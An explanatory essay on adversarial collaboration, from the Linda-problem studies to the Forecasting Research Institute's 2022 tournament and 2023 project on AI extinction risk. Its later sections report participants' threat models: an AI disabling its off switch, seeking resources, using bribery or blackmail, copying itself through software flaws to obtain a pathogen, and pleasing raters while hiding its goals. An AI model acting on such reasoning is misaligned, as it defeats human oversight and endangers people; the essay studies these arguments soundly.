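# Adversarial collaboration between AI risk optimists and pessimists

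## What an adversarial collaboration is

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which people who disagree decide together in advance what evidence would count, and then examine it together. Psychologists developed the method for disputes that an experiment could address. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, has applied it to a harder dispute, over whether artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, the end of human civilisation) before 2100. FRI brought together people who think this quite likely and people who think it very unlikely, first in a tournament in 2022 and then in an eight-week project in 2023. At the end of the second project, the typical forecast was still 20% in the more worried camp and 0.12% in the other. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the method can achieve,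 and psychologists have a few decades of experience with that.

### Critique, reply, rejoinder

Scholars who disagree usually do so in print, where one publishes a critique, the other replies and the first writes a rejoinder. The psychologist Cory Clark, in *Why and How to Collaborate with Adversaries*, sums up these disputes as a Scholar A who says that X is true and a Scholar B who says that it is not, both of whom repeat themselves for years and "die convinced of their own accuracy". Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, called this "angry science" in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge. The critic caricatures the opponent's position, refutes the weakest argument in the caricature and claims to have demolished the whole position. Hardly anyone concedes a point. Kahneman had been the target of such critiques himself, and one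 of his critics, Gerd Gigerenzer, had by then kept at it for thirty-seven years.

The bad temper is probably a lesser problem than the control a scholar working alone has over the materials, definitions and analysis. In *Keep your enemies close*, Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) complain that many scholars choose definitions that no unwelcome result can contradict. Kahneman thought that the bias enters mostly at the design stage and involves no dishonesty, because theorists are good at sensing which experiments will come out in their favour, and they run those. Two camps can then produce sound results for decades without either one testing what the other believes.

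### Where the method came from

In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people commit more strongly to a goal, and perform better, when they have helped to set it. Latham thought participation made no substantial difference, Erez thought it did, and both had data to support their view. According to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *It Was Science at Its Best*, they went through each other's studies and then ran a series of experiments with a third psychologist, Edwin Locke, as mediator. They published the results together in 1988.

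Kahneman arrived at the idea separately, after an attempt at home that went badly. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect they were studying. He would design an experiment, get her to agree beforehand that a certain result would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes she would explain why it fitted her theory. When she tested his view, he did the same. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". He explained that people reason forwards, from a theory to its consequences, so before a test they find it hard to invent the complication that would let the theory survive an unwelcome result. Once they have the result, they can work backwards from it, and the complication comes easily. People can therefore be sincere both when they accept a test and when they reject its result.

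Kahneman's best-documented later attempt was with Ralph Hertwig, a former student of Gigerenzer's, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) studied the well-known Linda problem in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described Linda as outspoken, bright and, as a student, deeply concerned with discrimination, and had asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people picked the second, which cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman attributed this "conjunction effect" to Linda's seeming more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller. Hertwig suspected that the wording was responsible. In ordinary English "and" can add two groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues",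 so some respondents might have been counting the tellers plus the feminists. He proposed the phrase "and are", which he thought would block that reading. He predicted that the effect would disappear with this wording, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

Mellers asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. The effect is present when the estimate for the narrower description clearly exceeds the one for bank tellers.

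| Experiment | Other categories on the form | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the initial joint study | one | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2, Hertwig's follow-up | none | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, Kahneman's follow-up | five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first round supported Kahneman's prediction for "and are", but the effect also appeared with a third phrase, "who are", where both men had predicted it would not. Hertwig then suggested removing the unrelated category (high school teachers) that students had been estimating alongside the one of interest, and with his wording the effect disappeared. Kahneman suggested including five such categories, and the effect returned. Each follow-up supported the man who had proposed it, but none of the three had anticipated the overall pattern.

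The article presented the method as new. After Locke pointed out that it was not, the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001) apologizing to him, Latham and Erez. More recently, Clark and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist best known for his research on forecasting, set up the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania to help scholars with clashing views work through the process. The method is still rare. When Tetlock, Clark and a colleague searched the literature in 2022, they ended up with 18 projects to contact.

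### The steps

Clark advises starting with definitions of the disagreement and the competing views, and working on them until everyone accepts them. Each side should be able to recognise its own position in the other's account of it. Some disputes end at this stage because the parties discover that they have been using one word for two different things.

Then they agree on a test. Under the protocol that Mellers and colleagues published, each participant names results that would change their mind "at least to some extent" and says beforehand how they would interpret a result that went against them. The arbiter records this because people misremember their own predictions. Many teams now also preregister, posting their plans for the study and its analysis publicly before collecting data. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whose own experience of the method was mostly positive, notes in *Adversarial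 Collaboration* (2021) that the parties must agree on what a good test would look like, not just that they need one.

Under the protocol, the arbiter controls the data, settles disputes over design, has the tie-breaking vote on where to publish, and may publish with only one party if the other withdraws. The Templeton Foundation is funding five large collaborations on theories of consciousness, for $20 million in all. These go further and leave data collection to neutral laboratories. Kahneman had heard that some of the theorists found this disconcerting.

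Participants should also accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose one more. People notice more once they have seen a result, and the second study lets them turn those afterthoughts into predictions. At the end everyone signs a single article. If they still disagree, they write separate discussions, at a length fixed beforehand.

### What would count as success

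Mellers and colleagues still disagreed when they finished their collaboration, but they thought this was fine so long as the work had produced surprising results, insightful discussion and new hypotheses to test. Others expect more, and people who argue about whether a collaboration "worked" are often judging it by different standards.

Kahneman had stopped expecting adversarial collaborations to change the participants' minds, which is the result most outsiders look for. He predicted that the consciousness researchers, who had formally promised to take unwelcome results seriously, would go back on their word. He saw the same resistance in himself. After the studies behind a chapter of his most famous book failed to replicate, he retracted the chapter but could not find one important opinion he had changed as a result.

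A decisive test can convince outside observers even if neither adversary changes their mind. In the Linda study, Kahneman declared that two of the three experiments had conclusively rejected Hertwig's explanation, while Hertwig thought it too early to say. Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) repeated the study with 1,032 participants. It found no support for the idea that the ambiguity of "and" was responsible for the conjunction effect, though a companion story about a man named James produced no such effect. FORRT, an open-science group that catalogues replications, lists the outcome as mixed, and tests of this kind in psychology are rarely much more decisive.

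Collaborators can also narrow the dispute. Kahneman worked for six or seven years with Gary Klein, who admired expert intuition as much as Kahneman distrusted it. Their dispute had seemed to be about whether intuition works at all, but they agreed on three conditions under which an expert's intuition deserves trust.

Klein and Kahneman also came to understand each other, though Klein still admired experts and Kahneman still doubted them. Kahneman concluded that the difference was partly a matter of taste, since Klein enjoyed seeing bureaucratic rules lead to stupid mistakes and he himself enjoyed seeing smug experts fail. Mutual understanding is worth having and is probably the easiest of these achievements to reach. It is also the weakest evidence about the world, since two people can understand each other perfectly and both be wrong.

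### What past participants report

The only systematic evidence on how often minds change comes from a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025). The researchers contacted all 87 participants in the 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects responded, most by questionnaire and the rest in interviews. About ten of them (34%) reported that beliefs had shifted, seven (24%) reported that they had not, and twelve (41%) gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated", such as that each theory had evolved a bit.

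Even the ten yes answers may not all come from people who changed their own minds. The question was "Did either of you shift your priors", so a respondent could answer yes because the other side had moved. Nobody said that the results had favoured the opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Isch and colleagues suggest that one possible explanation is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence partly by whether its conclusion is welcome. They also mention a more innocent possibility, that the results may seldom have called for a large change. An arbiter of several projects took that view, and thought that both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand.

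All the respondents had finished or nearly finished a project, and none had abandoned one, so the sample leans towards successful collaborations. The researchers relied on people's memories, sometimes many years later, and did not measure beliefs before and after. Two of the three researchers also run the programme that promotes the method. Respondents were positive about the experience, though they found the work harder than an ordinary project. Open conflict was uncommon, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only under the right circumstances. The results suggest that people rarely change sides completely, even when they volunteered, had an experiment to look at and saw the project through.

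### When nobody can run the experiment

Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* recommends the method for falsifiable, empirical questions and describes it as less promising where the parties disagree about what counts as valid evidence. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 falls between these cases. It is an empirical question, but no experiment can settle it in advance, there are no earlier cases to count, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to resolve the disagreement.

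So forecasts take the place of the experiment. Participants first state how likely they think the catastrophe is. This long-range question in dispute is called the *ultimate question*. They then look for *cruxes*, which are questions due to be resolved in a few years whose answers they expect to change somebody's forecast on the ultimate question. A crux serves as the agreed test, and a statement such as "if this happens by 2030, I will raise my estimate to such-and-such" serves as the recorded prediction.

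Mellers could collect data and confront Hertwig and Kahneman with them, but an eight-week project on AI risk ends long before most of its cruxes are resolved. It can only record how people expect to respond to future evidence, and Kahneman's years of arguing with Treisman suggest that people are poor judges of how they will respond.

The forecasts are probabilities. A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 20% was right, but about one in five of all the events to which a good forecaster gives 20% should happen. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a proven record of this sort of accuracy on short-range questions about world events. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Mellers, the arbiter of the Linda study. According to the magazine Luckbox, the project's forecasters outperformed intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Nobody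 has a comparable record on questions about 2100, and how far the skill carries over to them is part of the dispute.

Researchers usually report a group's view as its *median*, the middle answer when the answers are sorted. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 50%, the median is 0.2%, but the average is above 10%, almost entirely because of one person. The choice between median and average therefore matters a good deal when groups are small and probabilities are very low. The median also doesn't show how much members of a camp disagree with each other.

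*Existential catastrophe* has a narrower meaning in the 2023 project than in ordinary speech. It covers human extinction and any collapse that keeps the world population under 1 million or yearly world output under $1 trillion for at least a million years. Either must begin before 2100. A disaster that killed 90% of people would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

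## The two exercises and their results

FRI ran the tournament from June to October 2022, hoping superforecasters and subject experts would persuade each other and reach similar estimates of the dangers facing humanity. Their estimates still differed, most of all on AI, and the 2023 project was an attempt to find out why.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who studied existential risk at think tanks. The 172 questions covered AI, biological threats, climate change and nuclear war. Some were about outcomes less than three years away, and others about outcomes thirty or more years away. The Forecasting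 Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives known outcomes for 38 of the questions.

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, but FRI designed its incentives to also favour written rationales that made other people's predictions more accurate. Its call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, promised that participants would work in teams on explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction. The participants went through four stages of deliberation before forecasting closed on 31 October. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, adds that teams competed for cash prizes. As he understood the plan, the experts would contribute knowledge and the superforecasters skill at prediction, and together they should converge on good answers.

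Accuracy can only be rewarded if somebody can check it. That is easy for a question about next year, but nobody could check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so the participants ran almost no risk of being proved wrong about extinction.

FRI's report on the later project also contains the main AI results of the tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these medians:

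| AI causes, by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | about 6 |
| human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | about 8 |

The expert column covers the AI experts, not all 89 experts. Both groups thought a catastrophe was more likely than extinction because catastrophes also included outcomes short of extinction.

Experts also gave higher chances of extinction than superforecasters did for every other danger in the tournament, including nuclear weapons and engineered or natural disease. So some of the gap over AI probably reflects a general difference between the two groups or how they approach such questions. But the gap was much more pronounced for AI than for any other danger, and general gloominess among experts can't explain that additional disagreement.

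The two groups often agreed about short-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. Asked when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, the superforecasters said 2035 and the experts said 2030. Five years is a real difference, but it doesn't easily explain an eightfold difference in their estimates of the chance of human extinction this century. The similar short-term forecasts also left FRI with a practical problem, because if people who are worried about AI and people who aren't expect much the same things by 2030, waiting until then will not reveal who was right.

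Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed article on the tournament, that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They also found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These participants overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be, even though they had months to talk with them.

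Several people blamed the format. Damien Laird recalled in a post-mortem that comments and chat messages seemed to tail off as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, who took part, had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted forgetting that some smart people thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, so he was not ready to explain why he disagreed with them. Alexander thought that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that even a smart person could not absorb them in a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions.

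If these complaints are right, the failure to converge is weak evidence about the dispute, because the participants did not have a proper chance to change their minds. Alexander and McCluskey published their complaints in July 2023, after the follow-up had finished, but FRI had designed the follow-up partly to address such doubts.

### Eight weeks in 2023

The collaboration ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to test four explanations for the disagreement:

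- The two sides had not spent enough time on each other's arguments, or had not understood them. In that case more and better discussion should bring them together.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should agree about the long-run risk once they both suppose that some particular thing has happened. Two people might differ, for instance, over how soon AI will write code to improve itself, but agree that humanity would be in serious danger if it did.
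- They expected different things to happen after 2030.
- They disagreed about something more basic than AI, such as which kinds of argument to trust.

The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had taken part in the tournament, and all had put the chance of AI extinction below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. FRI looked for good communicators on both sides and left out people in the middle of the range, so the gap between the 2023 camps was far wider than the one between experts and superforecasters in 2022. The wider gap therefore does not show that the dispute grew between the two exercises.

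FRI published its long report first. A peer-reviewed article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

Before the discussions started, FRI asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's series *Most Important Century* and other material on existential risk from AI, which staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended. The project also included three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government research body. Most of the skeptics attended. The reading and sessions were a reasonable response to the complaint that superforecasters had never heard the case for worry. They did not address the opposite complaint, made by some readers of the tournament's results, that the experts spent too much time with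 people who shared their outlook and too little with thoughtful skeptics.

Most of the discussion between the camps took place in writing, on a forum and forecasting platform that FRI had built for the project. Moderators picked out the main areas of disagreement and opened threads on them. They had to step in a few times when people became combative. Each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp every two weeks. The two were supposed to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long, and a few pairs talked without a moderator.

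The moderators steered the conversation and asked follow-up questions, but they had less power than Mellers had as arbiter of the Linda study. FRI's researchers wrote the report themselves, and the adversaries did not sign a joint article. The report quoted participants under aliases, with names starting with A to K for skeptics and P to Z for concerned participants. Participants saw results along the way and suggested revisions to the researchers' interpretation of where the two sides agreed and disagreed.

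To find cruxes, participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers also considered some that AI experts had proposed in another FRI project. Every two weeks, the researchers chose around eleven promising ideas, quickly turned them into forecasting questions, and asked everyone for a "flash" forecast, with a recommended ten minutes per question. This produced 33 questions over the project. The researchers then worded the best four more rigorously and asked for forecasts that took about an hour each. For each question, people estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

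At the recommended pace, all of these forecasts take less than ten hours in total. Better cruxes may have been overlooked among the 250, or ten minutes may have been too short to work out what a strange event would imply. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that they may have missed the most valuable questions. By their measure, even one of the top cruxes would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the camps.

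The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked participants for three to ten hours a week over eight weeks, or 24 to 80 hours in total, and paid them by the hour up to that maximum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Individual totals ranged from 25 to 100 hours, with some people continuing unpaid. Part of the difference came from extra reading and question sessions, but the skeptics also generally chose to work longer on their forecasts and rationales. FRI notes in its project summary that the skeptics were also more likely to meet deadlines and answer emails, and wonders whether they were simply more conscientious. The skeptics therefore had far more opportunity to be persuaded than the concerned participants did.

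### The forecasts before and after

These are the two camps' forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Camp | | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics (11) | start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| | end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned (11) | start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| | end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, which Rosenberg and colleagues call "mild convergence". Nearly all of the change came from the concerned side, whose median fell by 5 points while the skeptics' rose by 0.02.

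In proportional terms, the two camps moved equally far, since the skeptics' median rose by a fifth and the concerned participants' median fell by a fifth. Proportions are the better guide to how much persuading remains. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds by the ratio of how probable that evidence is if the catastrophe is coming to how probable it is if it isn't. The skeptics' median of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832, and the concerned participants' median of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Moving the median skeptic to 20% would therefore take evidence with a ratio of about 200, down from about 330 at the start of the project. That is some progress, but 200 is still a very large ratio to get from arguments that both sides have already heard.

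The skeptics' mean forecast fell while their median rose. One skeptic began at 3% and ended at 2% or lower, and in a group of eleven with mostly tiny forecasts, that change is enough to account for the whole fall in the mean. The skeptics became slightly more worried or slightly less, depending on which average is used, and I would not put weight on either result.

The skeptics also disagreed with each other, proportionally more than the two camps did. Their final forecasts ranged from one in a million to one in fifty, a factor of 20,000, whereas the final medians of the two camps differed by a factor of about 170. The most worried skeptic finished at 2%, close to the least worried concerned participant, who finished at 2.4%.

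The two camps also disagreed widely about a less severe catastrophe. Under the strict definition of existential catastrophe, a skeptic could expect AI to kill most of humanity and still answer 0.1%, so the definition could have exaggerated the dispute. To check this, FRI asked for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of the human population within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer together than the forecasts of existential catastrophe. That is true of the ratio, which fell to 32 to 1, but the gap in percentage points was wider.

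The name "skeptic" can mislead, because many in that camp considered themselves worried about AI. One, under the alias Gus, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, since both were far too high. People who disagree widely about the probability can evidently still mostly agree on whether to act.

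Many participants also asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. Stella, a concerned participant, called her forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and Gus thought such long-term forecasts were very unreliable. Most research on forecasting skill concerns geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. When people are guessing this roughly about events decades away, a change from 0.10% to 0.12% is well within the amount that one person's answer might vary from day to day.

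### Why people changed their forecasts

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the 11 skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more raised theirs only to correct a typo. Although 15 of the 22 participants deliberately changed their forecasts, the skeptics' changes went in both directions, as one would expect if they were refining their own estimates. If they had come to find the case for worry convincing, most of them would have raised their forecasts.

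The concerned participants did all move the same way, and it would be natural to credit the skeptics' arguments. Their own explanations mostly point elsewhere. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and regulators and the public were starting to react. Three of the six gave that reaction as their reason:

- One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public concern had made a coordinated slowdown of AI research seem more likely. This participant mentioned a public statement by most of the leading figures in the field.
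- One went from 25% to 20% because the relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected, and expectations had already been fairly high.
- One went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and now considered it somewhat likely that at least the EU and the US would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk.

These three participants, who cited the political response, account for about three quarters of the decline in their camp's forecasts. Their forecasts fell by 38 points in total, while the camp's mean fell by 4.6 points, or about 51 points across its eleven members. The person who went from 60% to 30% accounts for more than half of the camp's decline.

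Of the other three, one had come to better understand how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. This is the clearest case of someone reconsidering an argument about the risk itself. Another now thought it more likely that AI would take control without causing an existential catastrophe as FRI defined it. That lowers the forecast but is hardly a move towards the skeptics' worldview. The last gave no explanation.

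The news and the project may not have had entirely separate effects. The participant who went from 21% to 18% had not really included regulation in the original estimate, and eight weeks of discussion may have prompted the extra thought. People are also not very reliable at identifying what changed their minds. The project had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news that spring but did not take part, so nobody can say how much of the 5-point fall would have happened anyway. The participants' own accounts are the best evidence available, and according to them, the skeptics' arguments had very little to do with the fall.

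The concerned participants lowered their forecasts, sometimes by a lot, when they saw something happen that they had not expected. That their views could change is encouraging for adversarial collaboration as a method, though not for this application of it. They were responding to an event in the world, and the project could only offer them conversation.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

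The simplest explanation for the stalemate is that each side misunderstood the position it was rejecting. FRI could check this in several ways, including through the forum and the calls in which participants summarised each other's views. The most systematic was a survey at the end of the project, which asked every participant for each side's three best arguments. The researchers grouped the answers and compared the arguments each camp gave for its own position with those its opponents gave for it.

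In the answers, *alignment* refers to the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off.

| | Both camps listed it | Only the camp that makes the argument | Only the opposing camp |
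|---|---|---|---|
| For lower risk | Extinction needs many things to go wrong; killing everyone is hard; the case for worry is mostly theoretical; people will probably be able to control dangerous AI | There is too little evidence that AIs would want to harm large numbers of people; 2100 is too soon | |
| For higher risk | Past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented; progress is fast; alignment is hard; instrumental convergence is likely; competition discourages caution | Survival needs many things to go right | Powerful technology that nobody understands well is risky in itself; very bad outcomes call for caution even if they are unlikely |

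The match is good, and some skeptics even sounded like their opponents. Blake, writing on behalf of the concerned camp, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude, on what they describe as moderate evidence, that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

The concerned participants' first argument was that humanity will survive only if many things go right, several of which seem unlikely. The skeptics left this out of their summary, as a reader pointed out in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project. The skeptics' own leading argument was that extinction will happen only if many things go wrong. One concerned participant, Yael, called both arguments "conjunctive", meaning that several conditions have to hold together. Under each argument, one outcome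 is the default and the other requires an unlikely series of events. If the skeptics had not noticed that their opponents started from the opposite default, they had missed something close to the centre of the dispute. Still, each person had room for only three arguments per side, so the omission does not prove that nobody had understood the point.

Participants could also pass the test from memory, since by the end of May they had been reading and hearing these arguments for two months. A person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it compelling. A harder test would mix genuine statements with imitations and ask members of the imitated camp to tell them apart. A list of arguments also doesn't show how much weight its author thinks the other side gives each one, and differences in weight would have to explain the gap between 0.12% and 20%.

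FRI asked participants what they thought of the other camp in general, but did not ask during the project whether they felt that the other camp had understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the other camp, and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied or very satisfied, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants added that the other camp had misunderstood their arguments or relied on factual mistakes. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarise, and that it may take longer than eight weeks to reach.

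The project therefore answers one of the complaints about the tournament better than the other. These eleven skeptics had been exposed to the case for worry. They read the recommended material, questioned specialists, typically spent 80 hours on the project, could give a fair account of the arguments, and ended with a median of 0.12%. There is less evidence that the concerned participants had given the skeptics' case the same attention, since they had no reading list of their own and typically spent well under half as long on the project.

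## The case for high risk, as the concerned participants made it

None of the concerned participants wrote out their case as a single proof, but put together, the reasons that Rosenberg and colleagues collected from them come to roughly this:

1. This century, and perhaps soon, AI will surpass people in the abilities that give them control over the world.
2. AI systems with very different goals will tend to want the same means, such as resources and continued operation.
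3. Nobody knows how to give an AI system safe goals reliably.
4. Competition rewards haste, so developers will probably build powerful systems before anybody does know.
5. Humanity will therefore survive only if many things go right.

The argument relies on "tend to" and "probably", and nobody claimed certainty. If its premises were certain, the conclusion would follow almost by logic, since a system that can outdo everyone and seeks what they have will get it. Even people broadly sympathetic to the argument drew very different estimates of the risk from it.

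### AI will surpass people

The two camps largely agreed on this premise. The median skeptic put the chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. They disagreed about how soon this would happen and how quickly AI would then become far more capable than people at everything.

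Xander, a concerned participant, reckoned that AI was becoming ten times more efficient every two years, with growing budgets adding another factor of ten. Ume thought that researchers already had most of the ingredients and did not need a "fundamental breakthrough". Several in the camp also expected AI to speed up AI research. "Once we build human-level AGI, we're not far off" from systems that far exceed human experts, wrote Teshi. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human ability across the board.)

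Kim, a skeptic, objected that many technologies help to produce more of themselves without causing explosive growth. Trucks carry truck parts, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. Kim added that AI companies could already expand their research a thousandfold by hiring more clever people, but don't because it would cost too much, so AI researchers that cost about as much as human ones would change little. Xander replied that AI researchers would cost far less. GPT-4 was then producing 600 to 700 words for six cents, and a company can build a data centre much faster than a child can grow up to be a researcher. Another skeptic, Dean, answered that data centres still take years to build and that chip makers probably couldn't even quintuple their output.

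Kim had already granted that cheaper AI researchers would be "a different story", and the bottlenecks Dean described are a reason to expect acceleration over years instead of months. Neither objection makes the premise much less likely by 2100, although a slower transition would leave more time to work on safety.

The skeptics also doubted that intelligence alone would be enough. Ash could not see how AI would cause extinction without "crazy advancement in robotics". Quentin replied that AI could get people to act for it, including through "bribery/blackmail", and could do much of the rest through computers. Vincent gave the example of a system that was very good at finding unknown software flaws and could copy itself. It might take over large numbers of computers, then obtain a pathogen through a cloud lab, which runs experiments for remote customers, or by manipulating people into sending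 one.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI can't do enormous harm without robots. It explains less well how AI would stay in control, because someone or something would still have to run the power stations once the people were gone.

### Different goals, the same means

The argument depends mostly on instrumental convergence. An AI that trades shares and an AI that proves theorems have different purposes, but each would do better with more computing power, and neither can do anything after its owners switch it off. Both therefore have a reason to acquire computers and avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave them those goals. They could harm people in the process without hating them. Xander quoted a saying well known in the field: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

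The project's most technical exchange was about whether this applies to the systems engineers actually build. Eve, a skeptic, relied on an essay by Andrei Plakhov, who leads AI work at the Russian company Yandex. Plakhov criticised the thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible kills everyone to free up material. He argued that no competent engineer would set that goal. In practice it would be more like "make a lot of paper clips in a small finite time" within a fixed budget, and the reward would level off once there were plenty. Engineers call this preference for modest, simple solutions *regularisation*. A machine with the limited goal might steal, evade taxes and get workers killed, but it would have no reason to consume the planet, because a quadrillion clips in a year would score worse than a billion in six months.

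Wesley, on the concerned side, replied that an AI can still benefit from seizing control when its goal has an upper limit. Suppose an AI scores 1 for delivering its billion clips and 0 otherwise. Its chance of success is 98% if it leaves its off switch alone and 99% if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch raises its expected score by 0.01, so the AI will do it unless the attempt itself lowers the expected score by more than 0.01. Wesley cited a mathematical paper by Alexander Turner whose results cover a wide range of agents, including ones that settle for a good enough outcome.

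Given this sum, the skeptics needed to argue that the downside is large, and some did. Ash pointed out that violence uses energy and exposes the attacker to danger, which is why predators choose their fights, and Dean thought deception would make a system perform worse. The concerned participants expected such downsides to become trivial for a sufficiently capable system. Wesley thought the reasoning that leads a machine to evade taxes would also lead a much more powerful one to take over. Eve accepted that machines could commit smaller crimes like tax evasion but denied that these lead to takeover.

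Wesley admitted that the theorems are not a general proof of AI risk, and philosophers have since argued this further. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the informal argument and the theorems, concentrating on an earlier model by Turner and colleagues. He concludes that neither establishes a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support the fear of catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses earlier papers by Thorstad and another philosopher, Gallow, and agrees that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory formal argument for the general claim. It adds that the lack of such an argument is not evidence against the claim. That seems right, and it leaves the premise as a plausible generalisation about agents that people can reasonably hold with very different degrees of confidence.

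### Nobody knows how to give AI safe goals

An AI that seeks power need not be dangerous if it wants what people want. Riley, a concerned participant, called such goals a "very narrow and delicate target". Stella noted that many competent people had made very limited progress on the technical problems, and took this as a sign that the problems were hard.

The work has two parts, which *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) calls by the field's usual names. *Outer alignment* means choosing an objective that would have good results if a machine pursued it. *Inner alignment* means getting the machine to adopt that objective rather than another that happened to produce the same behaviour in training.

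A failure of the second kind is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Suppose engineers train a program on mazes in which the exit is always in the top right corner. The program may learn to find exits, or it may learn to go to the top right corner. Both habits earn a perfect score, so the engineers can't tell which one the program has learned until they move the exit. If it has learned to go to the corner, it will still navigate the maze skilfully but end up in the wrong place. Stella thought something similar would happen by default with systems that learn from human data. A person can predict what an animal will do without thinking as the animal does, and an AI could likewise imitate people without sharing the motives behind their behaviour. In a new situation, it might do something that no human would.

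Several skeptics drew the opposite conclusion from the same training data. One expected a future superintelligence to be at least somewhat pro-human because it would "grow up" among human values. Eve described how developers correct chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second rates highly. During that last stage, developers can inspect highly rated answers and notice if they have rewarded the wrong thing. Dean added that early systems would be bad at lying and that people would catch them.

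Wesley replied that "the problem isn't them knowing what we meant, it's them caring". A model that knows a lot about human values can use that knowledge to please its raters whatever its own goals are, so good answers are weaker evidence than Eve supposed. They are still some evidence, and Dean's point about early systems is fair, provided that developers catch models that lie unconvincingly before they build more skilled liars.

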